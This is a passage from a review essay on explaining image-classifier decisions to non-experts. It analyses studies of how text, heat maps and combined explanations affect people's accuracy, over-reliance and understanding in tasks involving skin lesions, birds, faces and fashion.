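The average also gives all mistakes equal weight, although some are worse than others in medicine. The classifier mostly helped people avoid mistaking a harmless mole for cancer. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which is indistinguishable from zero. These two figures pool all four conditions, so they don't show whether text made people more likely to miss a melanoma.

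### Why people believed the text when it was wrong

In one example, the photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks unusual but is not melanoma. The classifier labelled it melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the label with reasons such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often cited criteria that were only partly met or hard to see in the photograph.

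This kind of mistake is hard for a lay person to catch. Anyone can see in the photograph that the mole is lopsided, which seems to confirm the explanation, but judging whether it is lopsided enough to suggest cancer takes experience that a short lesson can't provide.

To test whether an explanation's quality mattered, the researchers had three dermatologists rate each one for correctness and informativeness on a five-point scale. An explanation counted as low quality if its average on either scale was below 3. When the classifier was right, low-quality text raised accuracy 11 to 12 points more than low-quality heat maps did, and about 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar photographs. The p-values for these comparisons differ between the paper's main text and its supplement, but all are below 0.05. Among high-quality explanations, text did not differ significantly from the other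 two forms.

People thus followed poor text more readily than poor pictures. Zewe makes a stronger claim, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This fits the preprint's statistical model, in which low-quality text raised accuracy by nearly 10 points more than high-quality text when the classifier was correct. But neither of the two terms that add up to this difference was significant. And because the dermatologists rated explanations that already existed, poor text may have happened to accompany photographs on which people had more room to improve.

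When the classifier was wrong, high-quality text lowered participants' accuracy by 12 points more than high-quality heat maps did (p = 0.033). A text can earn a good rating for describing a mole correctly and still support the wrong diagnosis.

Average confidence rose by about two percentage points when people read text explanations, no more than when they saw only the prediction. But when the classifier was wrong, confidence matched accuracy less closely among people who had read text than among people who had other kinds of help (p < 0.001). Zewe describes the result as greater confidence in wrong answers.

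Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it is easy to follow. It gives a complete account of the diagnosis, whereas people have to interpret a heat map or carefully compare similar photographs. A phrase such as "irregular border" may also make people see an irregularity they would have ignored. The experiment didn't test either idea, and there are simpler explanations based on what the text contained.

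The text used the ABCDE criteria that participants had just learned, while the heat map showed only a location. The text may have been more persuasive because it matched the lesson, and a diagram listing the same criteria might have worked just as well. The prompt was also limited to reasons in favour of the label, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have encouraged a confident tone. The result is therefore good evidence about the short, one-sided arguments that a developer gets by asking a vision-language model to explain a label, but it may not hold for text that also gives the evidence against the label.

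For the general public, Xu and colleagues recommend showing how uncertain the system is in each case, or using explanations that are less narrative, such as similar photographs, which encourage people to compare. Their results give little support to the second suggestion, because although similar photographs did somewhat less harm than text when the classifier was wrong, showing the prediction alone did the least harm.

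### Does it help to decide before seeing the prediction?

A common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the classifier's. The two halves of the skin-lesion experiment tested this. People who saw the prediction from the start gave a first answer with its help and then reviewed that answer with the prediction hidden. Their final accuracy differed by only 0.5 points from that of people who had decided first (p = 0.650).

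The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who answered both photographs wrongly when the classifier was wrong. Their share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among those who saw the prediction first, but after the researchers controlled for other factors, the difference was not significant for any of the four kinds of help (p = 0.067 to 0.170). Columbia DBMI presents the order as an important influence on deference, but these results don't support a claim that strong.

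Deciding first may help a little, but there is also reason to doubt that it offers much protection. The 21.1-point loss with text occurred among people who had already given their own answer. For accuracy to fall that far, at least 21% of their answers to the misclassified photographs must have changed from right to wrong after they read the explanation.

Deferential participants had also done worse before they saw any prediction, with 65.8% correct against 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but the definition of deferential exaggerates the pattern. Each person saw only two misclassified photographs, and someone who would have got both wrong anyway also counts as deferential. Those two mistakes lower the group's starting score.

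### Physicians

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who are not skin specialists. Their task was much harder because they had to name the disease in each photograph, with up to three guesses, instead of choosing between two labels. Without help, their first guess was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points. Text raised it by 17.7 points, the smallest gain of the four conditions, although the difference between text and the prediction alone was not significant.

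When the classifier was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. The researchers attribute this to expertise, since a physician can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a lay person may use it to form an opinion in the first place. However, the physicians were right only about one time in nine in these cases, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen by 21 points. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among the students (p = 0.037). More training seems to make people less deferential, but the experiments don't show how much of the gap between physicians and lay people is due to training.

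### Wrong explanations for right labels

In the skin-lesion experiment, the quality of the text varied by chance. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues controlled it directly in *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using the bird-sentence generator that Hendricks and colleagues designed. Each of 69 people identified the species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with the classifier's label and a sentence. The label was right for six photographs and wrong for six, and in each group three of the sentences were correct and three were incorrect.

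A sentence counted as correct if it matched a field guide's description of the species the classifier named, so a wrong label could come with a correct sentence. For example, the classifier wrongly labelled one bird an American goldfinch, and the sentence described a small yellow bird with black and white wings, which fits that species.

The researchers used a short identification test to divide participants into 41 experts and 28 non-experts. The non-experts were not typical members of the public, because the researchers recruited mainly from birdwatching and conservation groups and among people who worked in environmental fields. With the classifier's help, the non-experts identified 48.8% of the birds (82 of 168) when the sentence was correct and 42.9% (72 of 168) when it was incorrect, a difference of ten answers. Overall, the non-experts scored below the classifier's 50%, while the experts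 scored about 57%.

Non-experts did respond to the quality of the text. If the sentence was correct, non-experts whose first answer was wrong switched to the classifier's correct label more often than experts did (p = 0.05). When the classifier was wrong, experts were better at keeping a right answer, whether or not the sentence was correct.

This seems to conflict with the skin-lesion experiment, where people followed even poor text. The difference may be that anyone can see that a bird described as having a white belly has a yellow one, whereas a lay person can't easily judge a vague statement about the border of a mole. But noticing a bad sentence helps people judge the label only if bad sentences usually come with wrong labels. Morrison and colleagues made the quality of the sentence independent of whether the label was right, so a non-expert who distrusted a label because of its sentence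 would reject right labels as often as wrong ones. In practice, how often bad sentences come with wrong labels depends on the system that writes the text.

No group in the experiment saw the label without a sentence, so the experiment can't show whether the text was better than no text. It shows that a correct label may help less when the explanation is wrong, an effect that studies miss if they vary only the label.

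### Does persuasive wording make it worse?

If fluent text leads people to accept wrong labels, more cautious wording might reduce the harm. Morrison and colleagues tested assertive ("This is definitely a..."), tentative ("This might be a...") and neutral versions of each sentence. The wording had no significant effect on how often people switched to a correct label or kept their own correct answer. But each person saw only four sentences in each version, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

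Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested a wider range of wording with 320 people recruited online. Participants read a table of facts about a person, rather than looking at an image, and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o, a large language model, also predicted each outcome and was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only its prediction, and the rest also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

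Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the text grew more persuasive. They had also expected more persuasive text to make people rely more on the AI, but only the neutral explanation led people to follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did (p = 0.03). With extremely persuasive text, reliance fell back towards the level for the prediction alone, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. People also took longer to answer when the text was extremely persuasive.

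A plain explanation was therefore enough to increase reliance, and more forceful wording didn't increase it further. This suggests that developers can't solve the problem just by toning down the language. The text in the skin-lesion experiment was also a short, plain list of reasons.

To find out why higher reliance had not improved accuracy, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at cases where GPT-4o was right and cases where it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes. With explanations, people followed predictions more often overall, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and the gap between how often they followed right and wrong ones narrowed. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results, but it matches what happened with the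 skin photographs.

Their finding that accuracy did not change is also compatible with the gain from text in the skin-lesion experiment. For a classifier that is right 70% of the time, text leads the prediction alone by only about 1.4 points in the earlier calculation. An experiment with 80 people in each condition would probably not detect this difference, even if the effect carried over from photographs to tables.

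## How are visual and textual explanations joined, and why might both help?

A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can check the sentence only against the photograph. A heat map next to the sentence might help by showing which region counted towards the label, but it might also make a wrong label look better supported. Which effect is more likely depends partly on where the map and the sentence come from.

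### Three ways of joining them

The simplest way to join the two is to make a heat map and a sentence separately and show them side by side. For the red-winged blackbird, a developer could compute a Grad-CAM map and ask a vision-language model why the label fits. Nothing makes the two agree, so the sentence might mention the bird's sharp black beak while the map is brightest over the reed it is perched on. The map comes from the classifier's internal numbers and the sentence from general knowledge about birds, but a non-expert sees only a contradiction and has no way to resolve it.

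A developer can instead have one model generate both, so that the sentence depends on the map. This should make contradictions rarer, but the viewer still has to work out which part of the map goes with which words.

Linking each phrase to a region saves readers from having to find the part of the image it describes. For example, "red patch" could appear in red text, with a red outline around the bird's shoulder, and "black body" in blue text, with a blue outline around the body. This linking relies on visual grounding, which *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) defines as identifying the region of an image that matches a textual description.

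### A model that points and writes

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) presented the first model that could both justify a decision in words and point to the evidence in the image. The model answered questions about photographs (visual question answering) and identified which of 397 activities a person was doing (activity recognition, a form of image classification).

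The model learned from explanations written by crowd workers. To explain activities, the workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..." three times for each of 18,030 photographs. They explained why the correct label fit the photograph, without reference to how any model had reached it.

The pointing and justification model works in five steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of features. The answering part of the model uses these, and the question if there is one, to choose an answer.
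2. The explaining part combines the features in each cell with the question and the chosen answer, and gives the cell a score.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights form the heat map, or attention map.
4. The model multiplies each cell's features by its weight and adds up the results to make a summary of the photograph.
5. A text generator receives the summary, the question and the answer, and writes the explanation one word at a time.

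The formula for the weights is:

weight of cell i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of cell i. Suppose a bird photograph has only four cells, and the one over the red shoulder scores 2 while the others score 0. The shoulder gets a weight of 0.71 and the other cells about 0.10 each, so the generator mainly uses the shoulder. During training, the model learns to give more weight to cells that help it write sentences like the human ones, without any labels showing which cells are correct.

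The model makes this map after it has chosen the answer, so the map may not show what the answer depended on. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, showed one map for answering and another for explaining. On two photographs of skiers, the two maps marked different evidence.

The 2018 results suggest that the gap between the two maps can be large. Park and colleagues compared both maps with regions that people had marked as evidence. For activities, the explaining map had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the human markings, compared with only 0.01 for the answering map. They count this as better pointing. Closer agreement with human judgement also makes the explaining map, which users see, more plausible, but it does not make it more faithful to the process behind the answer.

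### Could people tell whether the model was right?

Park and colleagues then asked people to judge whether the model had answered correctly. The judges saw the photograph, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's answer, which was right half the time.

| Explanation | Correct judgements, question answering | Correct judgements, activity recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
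| Text from a version without the explaining map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Full model, trained on general image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Full model, trained on explanations | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The full model did better than the text-only version by 8.5 points on questions and 4 points on activities, but the two versions also wrote different sentences. In a separate test on activities, people rated the full model's sentences at least as good as human ones 38.2% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the text-only version. Better sentences could therefore account for some or all of the gain. The comparison also had no group that saw only the map.

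The judges' task was also easier than a real user's, because they knew the correct answer. When the model wrongly labelled one photograph "vacuuming", its map marked an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner, and its sentence justified the label. A judge who knew the real activity could see that the explanation didn't fit it, but a user who didn't know would see a map and a sentence that both supported the mistake. The test shows that explanations can reveal what the model answered, a form of leakage, but not that they help people who don't know the correct answer catch errors.

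### Linking phrases to regions

The phrase-critic system that Hendricks and colleagues built for bird photographs draws a box around the region it finds for each phrase. Crowd workers found explanations with boxes more informative than those without 41.9% of the time and equally informative 49.3%. These are opinions, but one of the system's failures suggests that boxes could help viewers notice errors. A sentence described a black beak as red, apparently because the bird was holding a red fruit. The box was in the right place, so a viewer could look inside it and see the mistake.

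A box can also make an object seem to be in an image when it isn't. One deliberately false test sentence mentioned a blue backpack that wasn't in the photograph. The system still drew a box near a man's shoulder, although it gave the sentence a low score.

More recent detectors place boxes accurately, but an accurate box doesn't show how the system made its decision. In *Atomic Visual Entailment*, Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026) built a system that judges whether a photograph supports a statement. After the system chooses a label, a language model picks a phrase from the written justification, and a separate detector searches the photograph for what the phrase describes. The detector's best box matched a human-drawn one 83.7% of the time. But the box has no effect on the label, and it would be just as accurate if the justification had nothing to do with the decision.

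Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, tried to tie the links to the decision. They criticised the model of Park and colleagues for justifying answers afterwards without following the system's actual processing. Their own system divides a photograph into objects, answers a question about it and learns to write explanations from human examples. It learns only from examples that depend on the same objects as the answer. To check this, it uses Grad-CAM to calculate how much each object contributed to the answer and to the sentence, and compares the two lists:

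faithfulness score = cos(contributions to the answer, contributions to the sentence)

Suppose the shoulder patch contributed 0.9 to the answer "red-winged blackbird" and the reeds 0.1. A sentence that draws 0.8 on the patch and 0.2 on the reeds scores 0.99, while one that draws 0.1 on the patch and 0.9 on the reeds scores 0.22. The system discards examples that score below 0.3, so it would not learn from the second sentence.

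About 30% of the human explanations could not be traced to the objects behind the answer. Some may have been good reasons that the system hadn't used, but Wu and Mooney note that the system may also have failed to connect the words to the right objects. Discarding poor matches raised the average score of the generated explanations from 0.38 to 0.45, and a training penalty for mismatches raised it to 0.56. The explanations also improved on a separate check with LIME, but even with an average score of 0.56, many were only loosely tied to the answer. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the links between words and regions positively, but they saw only questions that the system had answered correctly.

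For image classifiers, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, derive the words and the map from the same numbers. A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of feature maps. TextCAM uses the same weights to add up descriptions of what each feature map responds to:

T = Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ pⱼ

Here wⱼ is the Grad-CAM weight of feature map j, and aⱼ is its average activation in the photograph. The vector pⱼ is a direction in CLIP's embedding space that separates training images that activate the map strongly from those that activate it weakly. The method finds a few phrases that together come closest to T. It then divides the feature maps among the phrases and draws a separate heat map from each group. For a photograph of an American egret, the heat maps for "long-necked" and "feathered" highlighted different parts of the bird.

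### Why both might help

The simplest reason to combine the two is that words can name a property and a map can show where it is. Zhao and colleagues tested TextCAM on computer-generated scenes of cubes and balls, using one classifier that identified the object's shape and another that identified its colour. For a blue cube, the two classifiers' heat maps were nearly identical because both covered the object, but TextCAM gave the word "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. It named the right kind of property in all 100 test images for each classifier. The test was easy because there were only six words to choose from, but it shows that text can carry information that the map lacks.

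Either the map or the sentence can be the more informative part of an explanation. Park and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered that a surfer was leaning forward. It wrote only that he was riding a wave, but its map made the lean easy to see. When asked whether the sky was cloudy, the model marked some patches of sky on the map and explained in the sentence that the sky was clear and blue.

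Each form might also expose errors in the other. If a sentence cites a beak and the map covers a reed, the viewer has a reason to doubt at least one of them. Hendricks and colleagues make a similar argument about their software, saying that its sentence generator and phrase-critic are complementary, "allowing one model to catch the mistakes of the other". A non-expert who compares the sentence with the map could also catch mistakes, but only those that can be seen without training.

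Research on education offers a more general reason. The psychologist Allan Paivio's theory of dual coding holds that people process verbal and visual material in separate channels. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, 2024) combines this with the ideas that each channel can handle only a little at a time and that people learn by selecting what matters, organising it and connecting the words with the pictures. *Research-Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction* (Mayer, 2023) reports 13 experiments in which students learned from words and graphics or from words alone. Students who had both did better at applying what they had learned, by a median of 1.35 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

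This result fits image classifiers poorly, although it is often the basis for expecting combined explanations to work. Someone who reads a textual explanation normally sees the photograph too, so they already have words and a picture. Adding a heat map is closer to what Mayer calls signalling, or highlighting the important material, for example with arrows or a spotlight. Visual signals helped in 11 of 12 tests, with a median effect of 0.71. The 13 experiments also had no graphics-only group, so they don't show what words add to a picture.

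The lessons in these experiments were also accurate. Students who better understood a diagram of a tire pump learned more about tire pumps, but someone who better understands an explanation of a wrong label may only become more confident in that label. *Domain Structure and Complexity in the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning* (2026) reviewed the 223 tests behind Mayer's theory and found that 87% used simple content and none covered ill-structured subjects. However, 96% of the tests involved novices, who are the relevant learners here.

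### Why both might do harm

A combined explanation gives people more to take in, and language models tend to write a lot. Lor and Lim (2025), in *Integrating Visual XAI and LLMs for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis*, gave four language models heat maps of chest X-rays and asked for clear, non-technical explanations. Across 12 pairings of model and map type, the average length ranged from about 960 words per X-ray, or about two pages, to about 2,400. Mayer reports that removing unnecessary material improved learning in 18 of 19 tests, with a median effect size of 0.86.

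People have to divide their attention when a sentence is far from the region it describes. In all nine tests that Mayer reports, students learned more when printed words were next to the matching part of the picture, with a median effect size of 0.82. This is a reason to link phrases to regions instead of putting a paragraph under the image. People also can't read a printed sentence and look at the map at the same time, so a spoken explanation might work better.

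Redundancy is a weaker objection. Mayer's redundancy principle concerns printed captions that repeat a spoken narration, and leaving out the captions had a median benefit of only 0.10. A heat map and a sentence rarely repeat each other that exactly.

False reassurance is a more serious risk, because two explanations that agree look like two pieces of evidence even when they share a source. Lor and Lim's language models wrote textbook descriptions of each disease when they had no heat maps, but referred to the marked regions when they were given the maps. The text agreed with the maps because it was based on them, so if a map was wrong, the text would tend to repeat its error.

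A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a classifier is right 75% of the time, and a heat map looks convincing for 90% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones. After seeing a convincing map, a person should put the chance that the label is right at:

0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4) ≈ 87%

If an independent sentence is convincing as often as the map and supports the same label, the chance rises to about 94%. But if the sentence only restates the map, the chance stays at 87%, and a person who treats the map and sentence as independent will be too confident. Even separately made explanations are rarely independent, because developers usually compute the map for the predicted label and ask the language model to justify that same label.

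### What each account predicts

These accounts lead to different results in experiments.

| Account | Prediction for people who see both forms |
|---|---|
| Words and map carry different information | They predict the classifier's labels for new photographs better than people who see either form alone, especially when a property such as colour matters. |
| Each form exposes errors in the other | They reject more wrong labels without rejecting more right ones, especially when the map and the sentence disagree. |
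| Divided attention limits the benefit | They do better when phrases are linked to regions than when the same map and sentence are side by side. |
| There is too much to take in | They take longer and do no better than people who see the more useful form alone, and longer texts make this worse. |
| Agreement gives false reassurance | They accept more labels, right and wrong, and grow more confident without predicting the classifier any better. |

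More than one account may be correct. People who see both visual and textual explanations could learn more about the classifier than people who see only one kind, yet also accept more of its mistakes. An experiment that measures only understanding or only team accuracy could therefore miss one of these effects. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed research on explaining models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. They found that evaluation methods were largely unsystematic and took too little account of how people process each kind of data.

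A direct test needs four groups that see the same photographs and labels. One group gets no explanation, one gets the map, one gets the sentence, and one gets both. The sentence must be identical in the two groups that see it, which it was not in Park and colleagues' evaluation. A fifth group could see the sentence with a map made without the classifier, like Nguyen and colleagues' map of the eye-catching object. If that map helped as much as the real one, the benefit would come from directing people's attention or reassuring them, rather than from anything they had learned about the classifier.

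## Does showing both improve non-experts' understanding of the classifier?

An experiment can separate the effect of words from the effect of combining them with visuals only if one group sees the words alone. Park and colleagues had such a group, but its sentences differed from those in the combined explanations. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used the same words in both groups and measured understanding by forward simulation.

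### Naming and outlining facial movements

Their classifier was a convolutional network that labels a photograph of a face with one of eight emotions. They explained its labels using facial action units, a list of visible muscle movements that psychologists use to describe expressions. The explanations took three steps to make:

1. The classifier processes the photograph and gives each emotion a score.
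2. A second network receives the features from the classifier's last convolutional layer and the eight emotion scores. For each of 15 facial movements, it decides whether the movement is present.
3. Software turns the result into a list of words, such as "nose wrinkled" or "lips parted". To make the visual version, it finds the points on the face that belong to each movement and draws outlines between them.

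This study controls content better than most because its words and outlines come from the same list. They still don't carry quite the same information, since "inner brow raised" describes an action, while an outline around the brow doesn't show whether the brow went up or down. Nahulanthran and colleagues acknowledge this difference and plan to try animated markings.

The participants were 280 lay people from English-speaking countries, in seven groups of 40. One group saw no explanations. Three groups saw heat maps made with LIME, SHAP (which also hides parts of the image to calculate how much each contributed) or a gradient method that marks individual pixels. The other three saw the words, the outlines or both.

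Participants first studied 14 faces, two for each of seven emotions. They did not see the eighth, contempt, because the test photographs did not include it. The classifier had labelled one face in each pair correctly and the other wrongly. With each face, participants saw the true emotion, the classifier's label and their group's type of explanation.

The test used 28 new faces, half of which the classifier had mislabelled. Participants saw each face with its explanation but without the classifier's label. They chose the emotion they thought the face showed, then predicted which emotion the classifier would choose. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they recognised the emotions, so no group had a clear advantage at the start.

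| Groups compared | Difference in predicting the classifier's label |
|---|---|
| Words and outlines against no explanation | Both together better (p < 0.0001) |
| Words against no explanation | Words better (p = 0.0002) |
| Words and outlines against outlines | Both together better (p = 0.0001) |
| Words and outlines against words | No significant difference reported |
| Words against outlines | No significant difference reported |
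| LIME, SHAP, gradient maps, outlines and no explanation | No significant difference among the five (p = 0.07) |

People were clearly better at predicting the classifier with words and outlines together than with outlines alone, but the tests do not show that the combination was better than words alone. Nahulanthran and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that the combination was significantly better than each form individually.

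The outlines may still have helped a little. The paper shows the scores only as boxplots, but the group averages can be roughly estimated from its rounded p-values. By these estimates, outlines alone improved scores about half as much as words alone, and both together improved them about one and a half times as much. This suggests that the outlines added about as much to the words as they did on their own, and that groups of 40 were too small to confirm it. The estimates show no sign that combining the two helped beyond the sum of their separate gains.

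Other researchers could check this estimate, because *DEFAULTS Dataset* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) publishes the participants' responses. They could, for example, measure the effect of adding outlines across all four relevant groups together (none, outlines, words and both), which would use data from 160 people instead of 80 and give a better chance of detecting a small benefit.

### Did the words give away the answer?

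Participants saw the explanation while they predicted the label, so part of the gain could come from leakage. The way the words were made increases this risk. The network that names the movements works like this:

movements = D(image features, emotion scores)

The second network, D, receives the emotion scores, which already contain the classifier's answer. If the classifier gives a high "happy" score to a face that isn't smiling, that score alone may lead D to list "cheeks raised", because happy faces in D's training photographs usually had raised cheeks. A participant who reads this will correctly predict "happy", even though raised cheeks had nothing to do with the classifier's decision.

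The list could therefore help people predict the classifier's output even if it described the face badly. D was over 96% accurate on photographs from the collection it was trained on. But the test faces came from a different collection, with unposed expressions and more varied lighting, and Nahulanthran and colleagues do not report D's accuracy on those.

Removing the emotion scores from D's input would only reduce the problem, because the classifier calculates those scores from the same image features that D receives. A safer test would show explanations only during the study phase, as Akula and colleagues did with fault-lines.

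Leakage also makes the comparison with LIME and SHAP less fair. Their heat maps mark regions that affected the label, but many expressions involve the eyes and mouth, so a bright patch over the mouth could fit several emotions. The list of movements is much easier to match to one emotion, so people may make better predictions with it even if it describes the classifier less accurately.

This problem matters less for the comparison between words and outlines, because both come from the same list. If the list gave away the answer, people who saw only outlines had the same clue, yet they did not predict significantly better than people with no explanation. People evidently found the clue easier to use in words.

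### The score for appropriate trust

Nahulanthran and colleagues also calculated a score for appropriate trust from the same two answers. When the classifier was right, participants earned a point if they predicted that it would choose the same emotion as they had. When it was wrong, they earned a point if they predicted that it would choose a different one.

The groups that saw words, outlines or both all scored higher than the group without explanations (p < 0.0001), but did not differ significantly from one another. Outlines also led to higher scores than each of the heat maps (p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that outlines may give people a sense of whether the classifier is behaving well, even if they can't predict its exact label.

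However, a participant can earn a point without getting either answer right. If a face shows fear and the classifier labels it "surprise", a participant who answers "anger" and predicts "sadness" still earns a point. The gain shows that people with these explanations were better at telling whether the classifier would give a face the same label they did. That is useful, but participants never saw the classifier's labels during the test, so it doesn't show how they would react to a wrong one. The groups did not differ significantly on questionnaires about trust and satisfaction.

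### Matching clothes and animals

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, tested words, heat maps and both together as explanations of image-similarity models. These models are related to classifiers, but they score how well two pictures match, such as a pair of shoes and a dress, instead of assigning a label.

They chose this task partly because heat maps are often uninformative for it. If the model matches a necklace with a ring, the heat map may just cover the necklace, which is the only object in its picture. The word "golden" would be more informative. Their method, SANE, shows a heat map together with one such word, called an attribute.

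SANE makes the heat map by hiding random parts of one picture and recording how the similarity score changes. It then ranks the possible attributes:

attribute score = φ₁ × presence + φ₂ × overlap + φ₃ × general importance

Presence is a separate network's confidence that the picture has the attribute. Overlap is how closely the heat map matches the region where that network detects the attribute. General importance is how often the attribute raises the model's similarity scores across many pictures. The three φs are weights.

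In an invented example with all three weights set to 1, a ring might get 0.9 for "shiny" on presence, 0.5 on overlap and 0.3 on general importance, for a total of 1.7. "Golden" might get 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, for a total of 2.1. SANE would choose "golden" because it is more closely linked to the match, even though "shiny" is the more obvious description.

To check whether these words described the model, Plummer and colleagues replaced pictures with similar ones that lacked the chosen attribute. The similarity score fell by 11.8% for fashion and 24.1% for animals, compared with 6.3% and 8.5% when they removed a random attribute. The test is imprecise because the replacement pictures sometimes differed in other ways, but it ties the words to the model's output more directly than a plausibility rating would.

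Each question in the user study showed a picture A and asked whether the model had judged B or C the better match, which is forward simulation with two options. The textual explanations took the form "B matches A because B is striped", with a similar sentence for C, so the wording did not directly reveal the model's choice. Each of the 59 participants answered ten questions in one of seven versions of the study. Plummer and colleagues describe the participants only by age (14 to 50), so some may have been experts.

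| Shown with the pictures | Correct, fashion | Found it helpful, fashion | Correct, animals | Found it helpful, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random heat maps | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Real heat maps | 56.7% | 100.0% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| Most likely attribute in each picture | 62.5% | 66.7% | 53.1% | 69.2% |
| SANE attribute | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
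| Random heat maps and SANE attribute | 65.8% | 75.0% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| Real heat maps and SANE attribute | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

On fashion images, heat maps alone lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, SANE's textual explanations alone raised it by 2.9 points, and showing both gave the highest accuracy. On animal images, the text alone gave the highest accuracy. Adding real heat maps to the text lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, while adding random heat maps lowered it by only 2.1 points.

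The study is too small to establish differences of this size. The fashion percentages would fit groups of nine people, with 63 of 90 answers correct for both forms together and 62 of 90 for words alone, a difference of one answer. The animal percentages would fit groups of eight, with 42 and 49 of 80 answers correct, a gap that could also easily be due to chance. Plummer and colleagues report no significance tests for the user study.

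The table clearly shows that people were poor judges of what helped them. On fashion, everyone who saw only the real heat maps found them helpful, although that group scored lowest. The group that saw both forms of explanation scored highest, but only 55.6% of its members found them helpful.

### Adding text to a heat map that people already have

Developers whose system already shows a heat map may only want to know whether to add text. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) studied this question with 128 people and seven explanation graphics. Participants saw each graphic once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can also read images. The graphic with text is a combined explanation, but no group saw the text without the graphic.

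Participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works" on a five-point scale. Adding text to the graphics raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96. Only one of the seven graphics was a heat map over a photograph, and it marked a suspected defect on a circuit board. This graphic had the largest gain, 0.53 points, but the gains did not differ significantly between graphics.

The text for the circuit board explained that yellow areas had influenced the decision strongly and blue areas had not, then pointed out the bright area at the left. It also warned that the map couldn't show what kind of defect the model had found. These instructions could well help someone who has never seen a heat map. But the text also reported that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. This could make people feel better about the system without teaching them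 anything about how it works. Trust ratings did rise, by an average of 0.26 points across the seven graphics.

The study did not test actual understanding, so the gain may partly or wholly reflect overconfidence, as in Kares and colleagues' experiment. Truss and colleagues also found that people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, which was not a significant difference, even though the circuit-board text was about 200 words long. Some people may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time puzzling over the graphic.

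It is also unclear how many of the participants were non-experts. The researchers excluded people with doctorates, but 59% of the sample said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly, a surprisingly high share for people recruited from the general public. Reported gains were larger among those who used such tools less often.

### Evidence from outside image classification

Three studies compared combined visual and textual explanations with at least one of the two alone, but they tested AI systems other than image classifiers. Their visual explanations were charts or highlighted topics rather than heat maps over photographs.

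In *Visual, textual or hybrid* (2021), Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert studied explanations of a model that predicted how long people would take to read a news article. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood the textual ones better. As with the facial outlines, adding text to the visual explanations improved correct understanding, particularly for lay users. This comparison doesn't show that lay users understood the combination better than text alone.

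The preference for pictures did not hold in a study of a health app for people with chronic pain. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested explanations of the app's recommendations, such as a mindfulness exercise for someone who had felt frightened during a flare-up. The visual version showed all the themes in the user's answers and highlighted those that had led to the recommendation. Only the textual version gave a medical reason, explaining that negative emotions can increase pain and that mindfulness can reduce those emotions.

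The study showed 143 people the textual version first and 119 the visual one, then showed all 262 the hybrid. Of those who saw the visual version first, 83.7% preferred the hybrid, compared with 73.7% of those who saw the textual version first. This ten-point gap is borderline by a simple significance test, but people's comments show the same pattern. In the visual-first group, 82 people mentioned that the hybrid gave them more insight, compared with 50 in the larger text-first group. Some people mistook the visual explanation for a summary of their own answers.

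Both groups saw the hybrid second, so some of the preference for it may reflect familiarity with the app, or participants guessing that the researchers hoped they would like the fuller version. The order doesn't explain why adding text was more popular than adding visuals, since it was the same in both groups.

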